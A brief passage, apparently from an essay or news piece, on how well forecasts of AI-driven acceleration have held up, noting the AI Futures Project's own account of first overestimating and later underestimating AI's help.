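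Forecasts about acceleration itself have rarely been tested. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed ones. By its own account, it first overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025 and then, if METR is right, greatly underestimated how much AI would help by late 2026.
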